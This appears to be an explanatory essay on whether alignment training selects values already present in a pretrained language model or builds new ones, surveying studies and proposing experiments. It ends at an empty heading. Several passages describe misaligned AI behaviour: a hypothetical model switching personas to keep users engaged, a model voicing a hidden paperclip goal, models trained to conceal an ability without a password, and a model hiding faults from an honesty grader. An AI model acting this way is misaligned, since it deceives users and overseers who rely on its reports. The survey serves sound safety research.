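# Experiments that could show whether alignment training selects values or builds them

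## Two accounts of where an assistant's values come from

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. To turn one into an assistant like Claude or ChatGPT, developers first train it for a very long time on web pages, books and computer code. In several much shorter stages, it then learns to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The resulting assistant behaves as if it had values. For example, it mostly tells the truth and declines to help with fraud. Nobody can directly observe values in a network, so researchers study dispositions, which are stable tendencies to choose in a certain way.

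Researchers disagree about how the short training stages after pretraining produce dispositions such as honesty and consideration. On the selection account, the model has already learned from its pretraining text how honest and considerate characters behave, and the later training strengthens those dispositions relative to others. On the construction account, the later training creates dispositions the model did not represent before.

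### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, the result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each character knows and wants, as well as grammar. A base model therefore learns to simulate a great many personas, or characters with traits and aims.

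Suppose someone gives a base model a conversation in which a café owner asks an "Assistant" to write a fake bad review of the café across the street. The text breaks off where the reply should begin, and the model continues it. In one run the Assistant writes the review with relish, in another it objects, and in a third the text turns out to be an extract from a forum thread about dirty business tricks. All three continuations are plausible, but the right prompt can make some more likely than others. Marks and colleagues recall that in 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request and got a rudimentary assistant without any further training.

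In midtraining, developers continue to train the base model on a smaller, chosen set of documents. The set usually contains a lot of mathematics and code, but researchers who care about values can write articles and stories in which AI assistants refuse to deceive people. The model then becomes more likely to continue the café page with a refusal, although it has seen no demonstration of one. It is unclear whether such effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which they persisted through later reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason at length.

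Post-training comes last and usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the replies in example conversations. One of these might show an assistant refusing to invent a customer testimonial and offering to draft an honest advertisement. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model that estimates what people prefer, or from a program that checks a sum. In nearly every run after post-training, the model declines to write the café owner a fake review but offers to help with a flyer.

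Most of a model's training happens before post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, a short stage on long documents, then SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse replies, then RL. For the larger model, everything before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, a good part of which went on repeat runs and evaluation. The stages also overlap more than their names suggest, because the team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining. The released "Base" model has been through midtraining, so an experiment that starts from it does not start from pretraining alone.

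### Selection

In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the fullest recent statement of the selection account, *The persona selection model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. Formally, pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, which leaves open whether the Assistant is, for example, helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence about the Assistant. When developers train the model to refuse the café owner, hypotheses on which the Assistant would refuse become more probable.

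If that is right, a training example teaches the model more than the behaviour it shows. People who won't write a fake review generally won't forge a reference either, and a base model's training data includes enough writing about people for the model to have learned this connection. A few hundred examples could then determine how the model behaves in a very large number of situations that none of them mentions.

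"Elicits" and "refines" are different claims, because eliciting honesty brings out something already there, while refining a character changes it and so involves a little building. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version for general readers, describes post-training as "refining and fleshing out" the Assistant "roughly within the space of existing personas", and "roughly" leaves room for traits that no existing persona has. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training has to teach Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, since no character in the pretraining text knows it. They think the model then represents the Assistant as someone who knows the syntax. They also name traits that they would want in an AI but that fiction seldom supplies, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, and they suggest writing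 characters with such traits into the training documents. The suggestion makes most sense if one doubts that post-training would reliably produce these traits by itself.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a forerunner of the persona selection model. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment training teaches it which format to use with users. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026), Zhou and colleagues' main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model good at following instructions.

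Later studies have given the hypothesis mixed support. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that reasoning kept improving as they added post-training examples, and that a model could also acquire new knowledge with suitable post-training. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that retraining only the last step of the network, which turns internal states into words, was enough to make a base model's output safe and non-toxic. The retrained model still fell short on mathematics and on truthful answers to tricky questions.

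Vergara-Browne and colleagues then tried to give the hypothesis a precise meaning. They measured how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can call on a pretrained model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to score 72.2% on school mathematics problems, where the pretrained models they tested scored below 30% unaided. This supports a version of the hypothesis for skills, but it applies only partly to values. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, and they describe models as "adapted" to a task to avoid confusion with alignment in the safety sense. A short program is also weak evidence that a disposition was there beforehand, because one sentence can describe a rule that nobody has ever followed, and a model that can parse the sentence may well follow it.

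Marks and colleagues write that they are "overall unsure" how complete their model is, and they lay out a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system, a neutral simulator in which every goal belongs to some character. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. Perhaps the most instructive case lies in between. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch to a different persona whenever a user's interest flags. The system as a whole then pursues engagement, although no character in it has that aim and the aim did not come from any training text.

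One experiment by Marks and colleagues is also hard to reconcile with the purest form of selection. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who promises to set one of two tasks by tossing a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability question and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off before the result. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas its base model typically gave about even odds across many variants of the test. So post-training had changed what the model predicts will happen to the Assistant, as well as what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into all the text the model writes, which would be consistent with most of their account, but they also list explanations that would not be. Researchers have also found some features inside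 the networks that only post-trained models have, which made up under 1% of the total in one study.

### Construction

Goal-directed behaviour does not require pretraining. Marks and colleagues themselves cite the networks that Silver and colleagues trained in 2017, which started from random parameters, saw no human games, and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by RL alone. Whatever drives these networks towards checkmate did not come from a human author. The analogy is limited because board games offer an exact score and endless practice, and honesty offers neither. But the example does show that RL can build a goal that was not already there.

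SFT fits the selection picture fairly well. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes it as a shift of weight among characters. If Larry is rude and Alice and Bob are helpful, SFT makes Larry's replies rarer without erasing Larry. The essay argues that RL does something more. Under enough pressure, the reasoning a model writes before it answers can become hard for people to read, and it is difficult to match such reasoning to any character in the pretraining text.

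The Assistant itself is also hard to explain by selection. *LLMs roleplay characters* points out that the first chatbot had no training data about the persona its developers asked it to play. Fictional robots were no guide, since they talked stiffly and could usually do more than answer messages. A defender of selection can reply that the model assembled the Assistant from traits of familiar characters, mostly helpful professionals. Unless someone specifies a test, whether this counts as selecting or building a character is partly a matter of definition. Pretraining text is now full of conversations with AI assistants and commentary on them, so a disposition that post-training had to build in one generation of models may already be there to select in the next.

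The amount of compute used for RL is also growing. The Olmo team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors after the first release. This extension took roughly 4,700 processor-days, more than a tenth of the roughly 40,700 used for the main pretraining run. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for RL rose from about 20% to about 28% as total compute grew. Later training can take a much larger share in commercial models. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the product page for a coding model, 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL combined, on top of another company's open model.

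Marks and colleagues accept that their account should fit better the less a model learns after pretraining, and that this support for it "may weaken over time" as post-training expands. They noticed no weakening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They cite mixed evidence on whether post-training can teach anything fundamentally new. Language models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data, but small pretrained models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Both findings concern skills rather than values. The growth in RL is also a loose guide to changes in values, because much of it goes into mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. A model could train on such tasks for months and get very little further training in honesty, or it could become less honest.

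### Why the difference matters

Developers shape an assistant's character late in training and with little data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so it is natural to doubt that this stage can produce a decent agent. If the selection account is right, a small stage can be enough, because the model has already learned to represent what honest people do in many circumstances and post-training only needs to select that character. If the construction account is right, the stage may be too small, and the values it builds may be unreliable far from the training examples or easy for later training to erode. The accounts also differ on what would happen if the assistant that refuses the café owner had to negotiate with another company's AI, which it could easily mislead. Its conduct would depend on what an honest character would do there if selection is right, and on how far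 a tendency learned from customer requests generalizes if construction is right.

However, selection does not guarantee good behaviour. A base model can play villains too, and a small push may bring out a villain as easily as a good character. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal for AIs in cautionary tales. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this.

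The answer also affects what safety work should focus on. If dispositions come from pretraining, developers have reason to edit what the pretraining text says about AI, and auditors can look inside the network for recognisable human failings such as resentment or ambition. If alignment training builds dispositions from nothing, they might have no human counterpart for auditors to look for.

Pure selection and pure construction are the two ends of a scale. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strictest form of selection, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the base model already predicts, is somewhat too strong. The answer may also differ from one value to another. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that an ethical outlook can do well on cases like those in its training but extend poorly and unpredictably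 to new ones if the pretraining text represents it too thinly. They trained a small model on four different moral constitutions, and the constitutions ranked differently on familiar kinds of request than they did when training had covered only one narrow kind. The link to pretraining is their guiding intuition about why this might happen, and it is plausible. Pretraining text contains many examples of courtesy to strangers but very few of equanimity about being copied, paused and deleted, so an experiment on courtesy may tell us very little about equanimity.

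## What each account predicts, and how a test could tell them apart

Both accounts are too loose to test as they stand. One way to tighten them is to write the base model as a mixture of personas:

p(y|x) = Σ wₖ pₖ(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, pₖ(y|x) is the probability that persona k would produce y, and wₖ is the weight the model gives to persona k. The weights add up to one. Post-training changes the weights under the selection account, but alters one of the pₖ or adds a new one under the construction account.

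Suppose, with invented numbers, that when the café owner asks for a fake review, the base model gives 70% of the weight to an obliging copywriter, 25% to an honest professional and 5% to a cynical forum poster. The copywriter refuses 2% of the time, the professional 90% and the poster 20%, so the mixture refuses about 25% of the time. Developers who want to raise that to about 82% can either shift weight to the professional until that persona has about 90% of it, or leave the weights alone and teach the copywriter to refuse fake reviews 84% of the time. Testing the two resulting models on fake reviews would not tell them apart.

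The two accounts predict different refusal rates when a user asks for a forged reference. Suppose the copywriter refuses this 5% of the time, the professional 95% and the poster 20%. If training changed the weights on these three characters, the model now refuses 87% of the time. If training changed the copywriter instead, the model refuses 28% of the time, as it did before training. An experimenter therefore has to test something the training didn't cover, because tests on the trained behaviour alone can't separate the accounts.

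Someone could still describe the second model as a case of selection by adding to the original mixture, at a very small weight, a copywriter who refuses to write fake reviews but is willing to forge references. If the mixture can contain any persona, every change counts as selection and the selection account predicts nothing. The account is testable only if its defenders state which personas the base model represents and how small a weight still counts.

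### Fine-tuning as evidence

On the strictest version of selection, fine-tuning does nothing except update the weights. Marks and colleagues call this the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. When developers train the model to give reply y to prompt x, the weights change by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

new wₖ = wₖ pₖ(y|x) / p(y|x)

In the café example, treating a single refusal as evidence raises the probability of the professional from 25% to 90%. A real network learns through many small parameter adjustments, so its numbers would differ, but on this view it should show the same pattern.

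Marks and colleagues find this view too strong, partly because of the coin-toss experiment, since learning about a character's tastes is no evidence about coins. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document that introduced instructions for making anthrax. The text contained no user or Assistant, and a pure predictor would have continued the list, but the model changed the subject every time. A third reason is that a small share of internal features exist only in post-trained models. Many of these concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's emotions, which is close to what people mean by values. Marks and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether such features extend the Assistant or were learned from scratch. Still, the departures from pure prediction look limited. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a cat poem without the usual dialogue formatting,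 it continued the text as part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would.

A cleaner test needs a model whose pretraining prior is known exactly. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built one by training small networks from scratch on nine million text games. In most games, a key opens a chest on four out of five tries. In a few, the lock has changed, so the key never works and a hammer does. A scripted player wrote all the games, and it switched to the hammer with a probability equal to the chance that the lock had changed, given how many times the key had failed. If locks change 5% of the time, that probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The trained networks switched 22% and 56% of the time, so they had learned the player's switching rates almost exactly.

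The networks were then trained with RL, with a reward for getting out of the room. Afterwards, they switched 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. In each case they had moved towards the better bet and away from the beliefs of the only player they had ever seen. That looks like a change to pₖ. But a player who hedges produces the same games as a group of decisive players, each of whom gives up on the key after a fixed number of failures, so a defender of selection can answer that RL may have favoured the players who gave up at the right time. The same pretraining text supports more than one list of personas, and whether the result counts as selection depends on which list is used.

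### How far a few examples can go

The conditioning view also predicts roughly how much training a rare persona needs. Suppose each training example is twice as likely under the wanted persona as under its rivals, so each example doubles that persona's odds. A persona with prior odds of 1 in 1,000 then reaches even odds after about 10 examples, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A persona at 1 in a billion needs about 30 examples, and one at exactly zero never reaches even odds.

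People often cite small datasets as evidence for selection, and the best-known case is the thousand examples that turned a base model into a decent assistant. But a thousand examples that each favor a persona two to one would be enough to select it even if it were too rare for anyone to ever observe in the base model. Even at 1.1 to 1, the persona at 1 in 1,000 needs about 73 examples and the one at 1 in a billion about 217. So if one accepts the conditioning view, a small dataset rules out a weight of zero but gives very little evidence about whether the disposition was common.

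A single example can be enough to select a rule. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe a learner choosing among m equally likely rules. An example that fits only one of them removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule, although its answer may be just a yes or no. They illustrate this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", which has several correct replies, including "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model that can add needs to see only one answer to know which kind the user wants.

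By the same arithmetic, training doesn't change the odds between two characters that behave identically in every training example. Suppose one professional is always honest and another is honest only when a customer might check. If a customer might check in every example, both gain weight at the same rate, and the odds between them stay where pretraining left them. On the selection account, the pretraining prior therefore matters most in situations that post-training never covered.

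### Looking for a disposition in the base model

If data requirements are a poor guide, one could try to measure the disposition before post-training begins by sampling many continuations and counting how many show it. Researchers on reasoning use a version of this called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Counting works well for common dispositions and badly for rare ones. Suppose an experimenter samples the café page 1,000 times and never sees a refusal. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and eight or nine examples that each favor a persona two to one would bring it from that weight to even odds. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, points out more generally that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. But a language model gives every string of words some probability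 above zero, so any response will turn up with enough samples. A refusal may also have nothing to do with honesty, e.g. if the page turns into a scene in which the Assistant is too busy. To test for a value, an experimenter should therefore count a pattern of choices across many situations.

Prompting the base model is an easier test. If a short description or a few sample conversations bring out the disposition, the base model can at least produce it. If they don't, the result is less informative, because a prompt can miss an ability the model has. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Fine-tuning worked best, prompting with examples worked reasonably well, and adjusting the network's internal activity was ineffective. A prompt can also give a false positive by supplying the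 disposition the experimenter is looking for.

The third method is Vergara-Browne and colleagues' task-complexity measure from February 2026, which is the length of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model to a chosen score. To apply it to a value, researchers would write a set of dilemmas and use the share of choices that fit the value as the score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small add-on to the network. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, compressed examples at middle lengths, and add-ons at the longest. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every measured length is an upper bound, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial. The measure also shares a weakness with counting training examples. In an ideal code, picking out a persona with weight w takes about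 log₂(1/w) bits, which is 10 bits for 1 in 1,000 and 30 bits for 1 in a billion. A program of a few thousand bits could therefore reach personas that no amount of sampling would find. The measure is better suited to comparisons, such as whether kindness to strangers takes a shorter program than an arbitrary rule that is just as easy to state.

### Lessons from the dispute over reinforcement learning

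In a similar debate about reasoning, researchers have argued at length over whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it better at finding solutions it could already produce.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers checked 25 hard school problems that the base model rarely solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that RL makes existing solutions more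 likely and narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

How RL works gives some reason to expect this. In one common method, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and training favours those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the general argument that RL on a model's own outputs cannot amplify an output that has zero probability.

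Later results suggest that post-training can extend what a base model can do, but each has a limitation. In *KARL* (2026), agents trained by RL scored higher with their best of two attempts than the base model did with its best of sixteen. Yue and colleagues, however, allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts, and their base models often overtook the trained ones only after many attempts. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated RL with short lessons in which the model learned from worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of its ability. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, whereas ordinary RL changed it by −0.5. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend what a model can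 do. The gain therefore shows that post-training as a whole can go beyond the base model, but it is weaker evidence about RL itself.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit comes from the reward. They took a competition problem that a model solved in about 4% of its attempts. RL that rewarded only the right final answer raised this to 10%. When they also rewarded correct intermediate steps, it reached 92%. They present this as learning a behaviour with negligible support in the base model. That seems too strong, since a model that succeeds 4% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the base model could already solve the problem. In another experiment, Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the right answer until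 its success rate was zero. The detailed reward then taught it many of the steps, but it still never got the answer.

When RL fails to teach a behavior, the cause may be the reward, but it may also be the training budget. In the game with the key and the hammer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the timely switch rarer and rarer in the pretraining games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made it rarer still. An observer might well have concluded that the model lacked the switch. But with four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it at the 1-in-232 level. The predictor of success was the number of groups in which at least one attempt would use the hammer and win. About 10 such groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance of learning the switch, about 35 gave it an even chance, and about 80 gave it a nine-in-ten chance. The researchers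 could calculate the number of such groups from the base model before RL began.

A grader of honesty can usually give partial credit, as when a reply admits one fault in a product but hides another. RL on values may therefore depend less on what the base model already does than RL on mathematics with a right-or-wrong score does. But a grader can only reward honesty it can detect, so a model that learned to hide its faults better would get the same reward as one that became more honest.

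### Eliciting and teaching

Supervised fine-tuning allows a more direct measurement, and Donoway and colleagues propose one called excess description length. To calculate it, an experimenter records the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the answer, on each example in the first pass through the training data, just before the model trains on that example. The experimenter then subtracts the finished model's loss on fresh examples from each recorded loss and adds up the differences. The total, in bits, measures how much information the model learned from the training data that also helps it predict new examples. If the answers are random, the total is about zero, even if the model memorises them.

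Donoway and colleagues expect that eliciting an ability the model already has takes little information in total, with each additional example contributing less than the one before. They expect teaching a new ability to take a lot of information, and the contribution per example may rise at first because the model has to learn several pieces before any of them is much use. The strongest support comes from an intervention they report, in which teaching a model multiplication beforehand turned a task that had required teaching into one that required only eliciting, and cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also finds that eliciting takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching, sometimes a few bits from a single example.

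*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier study from 2025, found that training between 10 and 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters cannot hold much of an ability, which suggests that most of it was already in the network.

The amount of training needed also depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked examples brought out substantial reasoning in a model with 32 billion parameters, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion gained little or got worse. The smaller models may have lacked the ability, or they may have had it in a form that 29 examples could not bring out, and this result alone doesn't show which.

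Nobody seems to have applied these measurements to values, and doing so raises two obvious difficulties. First, a model learns the format of an answer early and quickly, and Donoway and colleagues warn that this can look like the quick gains of eliciting. In alignment training, format includes a polite tone and stock refusal phrases, so an experimenter would want to score the model's choice and ignore the wording. Second, a small total shows that the model needed little further learning to reach a disposition, but it does not show that any persona already had it. Donoway and colleagues also restrict their analysis to supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet extend to RL.

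### Five predictions and their rivals

The accounts make different predictions about at least five things an experimenter can observe. None is decisive, because each result has at least one other explanation.

| What to observe | Selection predicts | Construction predicts | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A few examples are enough, and fewer for a more common persona | It takes many examples that cover the value's separate parts | A new value may be quick to learn because it is easy to describe, and an old one slow because the reward is sparse or the model small |
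| Spread to untaught traits | Traits that go together in the pretraining text change together | The effect fades as situations become less like the training examples | The training examples may share a tone or a general lesson that spreads without any persona |
| Durability | A familiar disposition survives unrelated later training | Later training wears the disposition away | One disposition may have had more training, or the later material may happen to support it |
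| Reuse of internal representations | Features that track characters in the base model also drive the trained disposition | New features appear and drive it | Researchers may find old features more easily than new ones |
| Dependence on pretraining data | The same post-training gives different values after different pretraining | The same post-training gives much the same values | The changed documents may have taught the value directly |

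The most natural test is whether training on one behavior spreads to others, as in the café example. The prediction has to be specific, because a model that learns to refuse fake reviews and also becomes less willing to help with anything may just have learned to refuse. Selection predicts that the model will also stop forging references but will still write honest advertisements. An experimenter could estimate this pattern before training by checking which traits go together in the characters the base model writes.

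The selection account predicts that a familiar disposition will survive training on unrelated material but change quickly under training against it. If post-training only shifts the weights on personas, contrary evidence can shift them back, and ten examples against a persona should undo ten examples for it. Comparisons of durability can also depend on the measure, because a drop in percentage points and a drop in odds can rank two dispositions differently.

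Marks and colleagues report that tools for splitting a base model's internal activity into features usually work on the post-trained model too. They caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features built in post-training, in which case researchers would keep finding reuse because reused features are the ones they can interpret. They also argue that networks tend to adapt existing machinery, as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for wings and flippers. If so, even a newly built disposition would run largely on old features, and finding those features would be only weak evidence against construction.

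The last prediction tests the cause most directly, because the experimenter changes the pretraining text and keeps the post-training fixed. But suppose the added documents show AI systems admitting their mistakes, and the finished assistant then admits more mistakes. The documents may have supplied a persona for post-training to select, or they may have built the disposition themselves, earlier than usual, leaving little for post-training to add. Testing the model between the two stages would help. If the disposition is already strong before post-training, the documents built it or brought it out. If it is weak before post-training and strong afterward, and the same post-training without the documents leaves it weak, the case for selection is much stronger.

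Using several of these tests together also helps, because a rival explanation for one result often fails to explain another. For example, a model might learn a value from few examples because the value is easy to describe, but that would not explain why changing the pretraining text would alter the outcome.

### What would count as a new value

The main objection is that construction may be impossible to demonstrate. Developers describe the values they want in ordinary language, and a base model already has the concepts that ordinary language expresses. Any value that anyone can describe is therefore a combination of concepts the model already has, so a defender of selection can always say that the model already had the value.

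The objection runs together three things that "new value" can mean.

A **new priority** is an unfamiliar ranking of familiar concerns. For example, an assistant might put honesty towards a stranger above loyalty to the company that pays for its services. Pretraining text describes many people who care about both, and at least some who rank them this way. Post-training may only have to favour that existing ranking, which would be selection.

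A **new combination** joins familiar concepts into a disposition that no character in the pretraining text has. For example, an assistant might trust a message from an exact copy of itself no more than a message from a stranger. The model has learned the concepts of copies, trust and strangers, but that does not give it a persona who behaves this way.

A **new concept** is a distinction that the base model does not represent. Marks and colleagues suggest that persona reuse might fail for AIs that handle inputs humans don't receive, such as readings from industrial sensors. A disposition that depended on an unnamed pattern in those readings would first need a new concept.

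Qu makes similar distinctions for reasoning. When a model already produces whole solutions now and then, RL amplifies them. When it has mastered every step but never puts them together, the problem is composition. When it lacks some of the steps, it has to acquire them. These cases don't fit values perfectly, since a new priority may also be one that no character has ever held, but the second case is the useful one. Qu cites an experiment in which models learned two functions separately and then, through RL, learned to apply one to the output of the other. In Qu's own experiments, small models that reliably performed every step could still fail to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to get them started.

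To be meaningful, the selection account has to claim that the base model represents a character who acts in the given way, with enough weight for post-training to select it. Understanding the words that describe the behavior is not enough. By that standard, a new combination of traits counts as construction even if the base model already represented each trait.

In practice, whether a behaviour counts as new still depends on how broadly it is described. In one run of the game with the chest, the model never tried the hammer on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. The behaviour was new as a rule about that obstacle, but the model had occasionally shown the broader habit of trying the other tool when the usual one fails elsewhere, and RL had strengthened that habit. Similarly, the assistant's distrust of its own copies could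 be a new disposition, or it could be an old, ordinary caution about unverified messages in an unusual setting.

An experimenter can limit this freedom by fixing the level before any post-training. This means listing the broader dispositions that might already cover the value, measuring how often the base model shows them, and predicting what the trained model will do where those dispositions and the intended value disagree. For the copies, a suitable case is a message that the assistant can verify came from an exact copy. An assistant with only ordinary caution would have no objection once it had verified the sender, but one with the intended value would still trust the copy no more than it would a verified stranger. The cleanest comparison would use one such value and vary only whether the pretraining text contains characters who hold it.

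## Observing values and personas at successive stages of training

The simplest way to look for selection or construction is to examine one model at several points in its training, without changing the training data. Developers save copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints, during training, and a few open projects publish them. A disposition already present before post-training is evidence for selection, and one that first appears afterwards is evidence for construction. Researchers have looked for the internal mechanisms behind a trait and have also scored models' answers. For one model, OLMo 3, the two kinds of measurement seem to support opposite conclusions.

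### How to find a direction for a trait

When a network processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers can be treated as coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted an existing method to base models, which do not reliably follow instructions. To find a direction for evil, they gave the model a description of a man called Alex who wants to hurt people, followed by the start of a sentence, such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The model finished the sentence. They repeated this with a description of a kind Alex. A second model scored every continuation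 from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both. They then averaged the activations at one layer over each set and subtracted:

v = (mean activation, evil Alex) − (mean activation, kind Alex)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as wallets and English grammar, largely cancels out.

To steer a model, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h at the same layer while the model writes:

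h → h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of v, μ is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. At c = 0.5 the push is half as long as a typical activation. Activations change size a great deal during pretraining, so without scaling by μ the same c would be a stronger push at some checkpoints than at others. The steered model gets neutral prompts with no description of Alex's character. If its continuations become more evil, the direction has a causal effect on the trait.

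### Persona vectors through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied this to 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and to four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They obtained working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens. The directions may form even earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text.

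At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors by writing that he would make things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, it wrote that Alex killed them. Random vectors of the same length and vectors recomputed after shuffling the labels "evil" and "kind" barely changed the trait scores. The real vectors moved the scores three to ten times as far as these controls did.

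The traits emerged at different times. Evil was close to its full effect almost as soon as the researchers could measure it, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that common and simple traits come first. That pattern would fit selection well, but four traits are too few to establish it, and the researchers did not count how often each trait occurs in the training text.

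The transfer test bears most directly on post-training. The researchers took vectors from pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the finished OLMo 3 assistant. Even vectors from early checkpoints brought out the traits, and later ones generally worked better. They conclude, "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Most of the tuning happened in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. DPO reduced the effect of the evil and sycophantic vectors, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had weakened only the impolite one.

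The results held up fairly well on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest published checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining, already had working vectors. But evil vectors taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus assistant, so the direction that works in the assistant for that trait formed late in pretraining.

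The early directions persisted only in part. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only about 0.3 between the earliest OLMo vectors and their final versions. That is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but it means that most of the final direction was learned later. The researchers also extracted vectors for evil from descriptions, dialogues and stories. These had similarities below 0.5 with one another, but all of them made text more evil, so there seem to be many directions with this effect. The effects were modest. On the final base model, the description vector raised the average evil score from about 2 to about 14 out of 100, and scores varied widely between replies.

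The term "volume" implies slightly more than the measurements show. The study measured how far an outside push moves each model. A weaker response after DPO could mean that post-training weakened an existing evil character, or that it built something new that counteracts the push, such as a habit of refusing. The experiment does show that post-training leaves the old directions usable, but not whether the assistant's own good conduct depends on them.

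### Inherited directions in finished assistants

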